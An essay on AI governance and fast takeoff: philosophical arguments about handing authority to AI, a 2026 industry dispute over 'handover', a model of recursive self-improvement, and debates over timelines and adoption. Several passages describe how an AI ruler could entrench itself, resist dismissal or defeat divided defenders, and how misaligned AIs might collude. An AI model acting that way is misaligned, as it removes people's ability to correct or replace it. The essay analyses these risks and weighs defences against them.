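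The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1986 that politics improves people only as a by-product of trying to decide well. Jurors take their duty seriously because the verdict matters. If everyone knew that an AI would reach a better verdict, jury service would become more like an exercise for the jurors' own benefit. People still play Go seriously although programs beat them, but a game of Go doesn't decide whether someone goes to prison. The value of taking part is therefore a good reason to leave people many real decisions, especially local ones whose mistakes a town can survive, but a weak reason to let them overrule an AI with better judgement in an epidemic.

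### Removing a ruler without violence

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to focus on who should rule. He proposed that they ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. His test of a democracy is whether people can get rid of their government without bloodshed.

To dismiss a bad ruler, citizens only have to notice that something is hurting them, which is much easier than finding the best policy. China's farmers in the Maoist famine knew they were starving, regardless of the harvest statistics, but they had no peaceful way to dismiss the people who were taking their grain. Popper's argument therefore still works if the AI is far cleverer than everyone it rules, provided that its mistakes cause harm people can notice. It works less well for slow or hidden harms,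 like the cancers that diethylstilbestrol caused a generation later.

A persuasive ruler is a more serious problem. An AI that can out-argue elite debaters would find it difficult to convince hungry people that they are full, but it might well convince them that the weather was to blame, or that any other government would have done worse. An AI ruler might also entrench itself. If it counts the votes, runs the payment system and commands the police, an election can't remove it unless it agrees to go. Even an AI willing to go could become impossible to dismiss once nobody else knew how to run the hospitals.

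A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI turns harmful, $r$ the chance that people then manage to remove it, and $H$ the harm they prevent by doing so. Let $q$ be the chance that people remove a good AI by mistake, and $C$ the cost of that mistake. Judged purely by results, the power of removal is worth keeping if

$$p\,r\,H > q\,C$$

Suppose the harm is a hundred times as great as the harm from a mistaken removal, so that $H$ is 100 and $C$ is 1. If $p$ is 1 per cent, $r$ is 50 per cent and $q$ is 20 per cent, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2, so people should keep the power to remove the AI. If persuasion or entrenchment cuts $r$ to 10 per cent, the left side falls to 0.1 and the power would do more harm than good. A formal right to dismiss the AI does little good unless people also have news sources and vote counts that the AI doesn't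 control, and staff who regularly practise running essential services without it.

It would help if the AI didn't resist. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down, even when it has reasons not to. Rost notes that nobody yet knows whether a system capable of resisting can be made corrigible.

An AI that voters can dismiss doesn't have final authority, so Popper's test rules out giving final authority to any AI, even one that would never do wrong. The test still allows people to delegate almost anything to an AI, provided they can take back the powers they delegate.

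### The lives that refusing would cost

Instrumentalists hold that only results can justify a form of government. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that a vote is very different from a patient's right to refuse surgery, because a voter helps decide what happens to everyone else. He thinks that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, and that only good results can justify giving anyone that power. He supports democracy because he thinks it works better than the alternatives. Arneson was not writing about AI, but if an AI reliably governed better, he would no longer have that reason to support democracy. Lechterman concludes that once the technical problems were solved, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing decisions to the algocrat as a moral obligation.

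Some older objections to rule by the wise do little against this argument. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to be everyone else's guardians. As Rost points out, an AI might have the knowledge, so Dahl's followers have to decide whether they object to all guardians or only to human ones.

The most forceful argument for handing control to an AI is that doing so would save lives. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news site Axios, attributes a version of this argument to Dario Amodei and others. In this version, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If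 self-driving cars killed a fifth as many, each year's delay in switching to them would mean about 32,000 more deaths.

But a legislature could save those lives by voting to allow or require self-driving cars. If people keep final authority, the only additional deaths are those that result when they reject or delay good advice. There could still be a great many, since people have often resisted vaccines and seat belts. A child who dies because a majority ignored the AI never agreed to die for other people's self-government. Anyone who sides with Estlund has to accept that protecting people's right to govern themselves may lead to some avoidable deaths.

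The word "demonstrably" limits the comparison with cars. Everyone agrees that road deaths are bad, and anyone can count them, but most of what governments do has no such measure. The demonstration would also have to come before the handover, while people could still switch the AI off. Even a perfect record from that period would be weaker evidence of how the AI would behave once people could no longer switch it off.

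The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if people built a godlike AI and had convinced themselves that its goals were entirely right, he would prefer to let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this passage and asks how anyone could establish that the AI's goals were right, and when most of humanity would get to consent. The staff of one company might be convinced while billions of other people were not. A worldwide vote in favour would answer part of her objection, but an irreversible handover would also bind people not yet born, who couldn't change it the way later generations can amend a constitution.

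### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel between AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they think it is inevitable, rather than because they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* on November 18.

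Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports. Neither named Anthropic.

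On November 25, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees share the view that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they would be right to, if they can do it safely. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

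Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He said no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. This view is close to Estlund's position and incompatible with Arneson's.

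Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it carry out tasks. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that his examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He said giving AI more independence in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

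The rivals' stated views are fairly similar. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and on November 30 he and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. All three companies are still building systems that do more and more work by themselves.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Amodei's quoted remark about life-critical cases doesn't prove that he supports one, because a self-driving car is also a life-critical case. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to supporting one when it describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute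 resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if the AI derives its criteria from human values.

That example shows why the line is hard to maintain. Driving a car is a task, but deciding how much risk the car should take with pedestrians to protect its passengers means deciding whose safety counts for more. A country could hand over thousands of such decisions, one task at a time, without ever voting to do so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear that people may stop understanding finance and politics, even though nobody has formally replaced their governments. It would help to ask whether each task involves weighing some people's claims against others', and whether people could still take it back.

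In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) thinks Amodei's appeal to democracy comes too late. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei has made that decision for everyone else. This objection applies equally to Altman and Wang, and it holds however well an AI would govern, because a company that builds one without asking has already used power over other people.

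Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that a handover is a bad outcome but thinks the people who oppose it have no workable plan for avoiding it. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligent AI is either worse or too unstable to last. He may be right even if Estlund is entirely right about authority, because people can have a right to decide and still lose the power to do it.

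## What proponents of a fast takeoff reply

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept everything that Estlund and Popper say about who ought to rule. Their reply is that whether people should decide and whether they will be able to are different questions. Belgium had every right to stay neutral in 1914, and the German army marched through it anyway. An AI that doesn't need human judgement may not wait for it, and neither may a company or government that has such an AI working for it. In steps, the argument is:

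1. AI will soon do most of the research that improves AI.
2. It will then improve faster than laws and institutions can respond.
3. A system that is far enough ahead can take decisions out of people's hands.
4. So people may lose the power to decide, whatever right they have to it.

Voters would have much less influence over AI if it improved quickly. They could change course a dozen times if AI took fifty years to get from human level to superintelligence at the expert threshold, but if it took eighteen months, many of them would not get to vote at all in that time.

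### A model of the feedback loop

Let $S$ be the capability of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do when running it. If $S$ doubles, the same data centres do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let $R$ be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. A simple model of Good's feedback loop assumes that

$$S = R^{\,r}$$

The exponent $r$ measures how strongly capability grows with total research. If $r$ is 2, doubling the total research quadruples capability. If $r$ is 0.5, doubling capability takes four times the total research.

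The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so the effort at any moment is proportional to $S$. Each doubling of capability then has two effects. It doubles the speed of research, and it multiplies the research that the next doubling requires by $2^{1/r}$, because the easier improvements have gone. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

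| $r$ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 years |

When $r$ is below 1, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion. When $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time. With $r$ at 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That is impossible, so something missing from the model must slow the process before then.

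The model ignores the fact that software can't become more efficient forever, so $r$ must fall at some point. It also ignores the computing power that experiments need. Twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips will probably make less than twice as much progress. People still do much of the research, and until AI takes over nearly all of it, the loop will be weaker than the model implies. However, the model also holds the number of chips constant, while companies are adding more all the time, which would speed up progress.

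Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a fuller model that includes limits on efficiency and the initial boost from automating research. They put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6 at the start, with a middle value of 1.2. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about 58 per cent of it lies above 1. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated $r$ at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

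These estimates come from periods when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both increasing, and their contributions are hard to separate. If much of the progress came from the extra computing power, $r$ for research on a fixed stock of chips is lower than estimated. So the estimates fall on both sides of 1, and a small difference near 1 changes the outcome completely.

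### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this figure among three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The figure measures the share of work Claude led, not the progress that resulted, and AI may have started with the easiest quarter of the work.

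METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion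 on trust.

Anthropic's jump in pace in late 2025 may just reflect a change in training that OpenAI had made earlier, rather than AI doing research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length. Nobody credited that doubling to AI doing research, because the AI of the time wasn't good enough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this account, since it dates a 90 per cent acceleration across the whole industry to April 2024. METR's view partly fits too, because it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and AI's help has mattered more since. Telling the two explanations apart would take several more months of data, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

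In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the *pretraining loss* of 13 models tested on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

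Much of this may be catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A measure that hardly moved during those years could easily exaggerate current progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability don't show the same break. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models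 gain from writing longer answers.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will pass the expert threshold, becoming better than top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028.

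They infer from METR's figures that progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI has multiplied the pace by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

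Several methods give similar dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Most of these methods rely on information from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic's jump has the cause that nostalgebraist suspects, most of the dates are too early.

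The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to research, which matters most for the feedback loop, was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted by then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nonetheless moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the group thought events were five months ahead of the scenario. The group's readiness to revise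 its forecasts shows that it pays attention to evidence, but another surprise could move the dates back again.

AI may also progress faster in research than in other work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six leading models tried real tasks from Epoch's office in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How long laws and elections take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force a little over 39 months later, in August 2024. Many of its rules applied only after that. In the model with $r$ at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software capability doubles nine times in 39 months, to about 500 times its starting level. With $r$ at 1, it grows about tenfold. Even in the slower case, legislators would be regulating something very different from what they had first discussed.

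Americans elected a Congress in November 2026 and will not elect another until November 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the superhuman researcher will arrive between those two elections, and AI past the expert threshold may arrive then too. Voters could not judge how their representatives had responded until afterwards.

Legislatures aren't always slow, so a fast takeoff doesn't rule out a fast law. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, and it became law six days later. But that speed was possible because everyone could see the emergency, and people outside an AI company may not be able to see its most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the recent acceleration shows up only if you count models that the companies haven't released. A legislature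 could therefore lose time noticing the problem as well as debating it.

### An advantage over whoever resists

Proponents reply that, contrary to what critics sometimes assume, an AI well short of humanity's combined capacity could still defeat it if people coordinate badly. They argue that taking control requires only an advantage over whoever actually resists. Suppose an attacker has a strength of 40 and three defenders have strengths of 30, 20 and 10. Together the defenders have 60 and win, but if each waits to see what happens to the others, the attacker beats them one at a time.

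In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argued that small groups of people have overpowered much larger ones. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, although Atahualpa had an army of thousands around him. The Spaniards were not cleverer than the Incas, but they had steel, horses and surprise, and the empire had just been through a civil war. The AI Futures Project similarly says that even if AI never got past the level of the brightest humans, people would face minds of that level running many times faster than their own, in as many copies as anyone chose to make.

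But Pizarro needed thousands of local allies to hold what he had taken, and European diseases had already done enormous damage. An AI without hands would need human helpers even more, at least at first. It might find them, since a government hoping to beat a rival might welcome its help, but any helper could refuse or reveal the plan.

The best answer to the reply is that defenders have AI too. If a hostile system searches for flaws in a power grid's software, the grid's operators can use another system to find and fix them first. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in such defences instead of restricting the technology.

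How much this helps depends on how far ahead the attacker is. If capability doubles every twelve months, a system with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable. A fast takeoff would therefore make a balance between rival systems much harder to keep, unless the rivals could catch up by copying, which they might well be able to do. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. They regard this as a danger, but theft would also make it harder for one system to stay far ahead of the others.

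The AI Futures Project has a different objection, which applies even when the systems are equally strong. The defenders' AI may not defend them if it is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from theirs. In the group's scenario, the United States and China set misaligned AIs against each other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The group grants that defence might be possible if only some AIs were misaligned, but worries that all of them will be unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

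Companies train their models in similar ways, and the models tend to give the same wrong answers, so they could plausibly share other faults too. But systems with the same fault wouldn't necessarily cooperate. Two systems that each sought power for themselves would have as much trouble trusting each other as two ambitious generals. The reply does show that people could lose control long before AI passes the combined threshold, but not that the first system to try taking control would succeed.

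### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders haven't supplied the extraordinary evidence it needs.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the model already allows for this, since it assumes that every doubling needs more research than the last. The outcome depends on how much more. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent,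 and dividing one by the other gives an $r$ of about 5. If chips had been able to design chips, an $r$ that high would have led to an explosion. Bloom's figures for the American economy as a whole give an $r$ of only about 0.3. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't show on its own whether AI research would lead to an explosion.

Thorstad's argument about intelligence itself is harder to answer. For decades computers became exponentially more powerful, yet chess programs' ratings and the quality of weather forecasts rose at a roughly steady rate. If intelligence behaves like this, each doubling of the research that software does per chip adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, and software that does a thousand times as much is nowhere near a thousand times as intelligent. A proponent can reply that when $r$ is above 1, those fixed amounts arrive at shorter and shorter intervals,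 so progress still speeds up. That is correct, but only until the software nears its limits. If it does so after ten doublings, its intelligence will have risen by ten modest steps.

This casts doubt on the claim that AI could become "orders of magnitude more intelligent", a phrase that is also hard to define. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI could pass the expert threshold, which might take only a few such steps, or to the argument about taking control, which requires only a decisive advantage.

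Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks, which recent work has tried to quantify. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies Amdahl's law to coding. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI can't help with the other half, even instant coding only doubles the pace. That limit no longer applies once AI can also choose the experiments and interpret the results. The computing power to run them then becomes the scarce resource.

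Estimates of how tight that limit is vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making research staff five times as fast would double the overall pace of progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the same doubling requires staff to be about eight times as fast, and a statement by Anthropic implied roughly forty times. Better software loosens the limit, because an algorithm that needs half the computing lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But some results appear only in very large and expensive runs, which clever planning can't replace. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which Mowshowitz regrets.

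Narayanan and Kapoor think the tightest limits are outside the laboratory. Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop much like the one that taught AlphaZero chess, but it took over two decades instead of a few hours, because nobody could put unsafe cars on the road to collect data. They expect similar delays with drugs and economic policy, where learning means experimenting on people. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the delay came from how much data the AI needed, and future AI may need less. This is a fair reply about driving, although the teenager has also had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving about. It is weaker for drugs like diethylstilbestrol, whose harm appeared only a generation later.

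### Whether slow adopters hold AI back

Even if companies build extraordinary AI, it may sit unused. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as who gets bail, rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After experiences like that, institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this slow adoption would keep AI's effects gradual however fast AI methods improved, because benefits and dangers come mainly from using AI rather than inventing it.

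The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest adopters, such as doctors who use ChatGPT, set the pace. It also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's social network X released a version of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

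Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. They argue that people can try a technology quickly and still take years to reorganise their work around it, as factories did with electric motors. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

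For a takeoff, though, only a few adopters matter. The AI Futures Project lists the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI company can use its newest model to help develop the next one without waiting for hospitals to buy anything, and few rules stop it from doing so. If Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is roughly right, adoption has been very fast in AI development, where the feedback loop would run. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the role of automation in AI development to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project says it expects no sudden jump either, but progress can be smooth and still very fast.

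Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit what such an AI could do. Without access to factories, bank accounts or weapons, it would have to get that access from people by persuasion, theft or permission. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap, because armed forces that fear falling behind a rival have the strongest reason to grant access early. On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and courts but weak for AI companies.

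### Deciding beforehand

Many people who expect a fast takeoff soon still see a need for collective political judgement. They say that if an AI might one day be able to ignore what people decide, people have to decide before it exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It defined this as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is roughly the expert threshold. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were among the first to sign.

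Public buy-in is a matter of legitimacy, separate from the scientific consensus on safety. The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, or whether a majority in one country could give it on behalf of the rest. A law like the Sanders–Casar bill would settle these questions only for the United States.

Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, then governments to reach an international agreement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a milder approach, in which companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and don't cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", though he thinks loss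 alone would make a poor limit, partly because it doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. Limits that companies set for themselves might slow a takeoff, but they would leave the decision with the companies, without the public's agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose bans, partly because they think a free state shouldn't restrict people based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But they and the AI Futures Project support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75 per cent allies.
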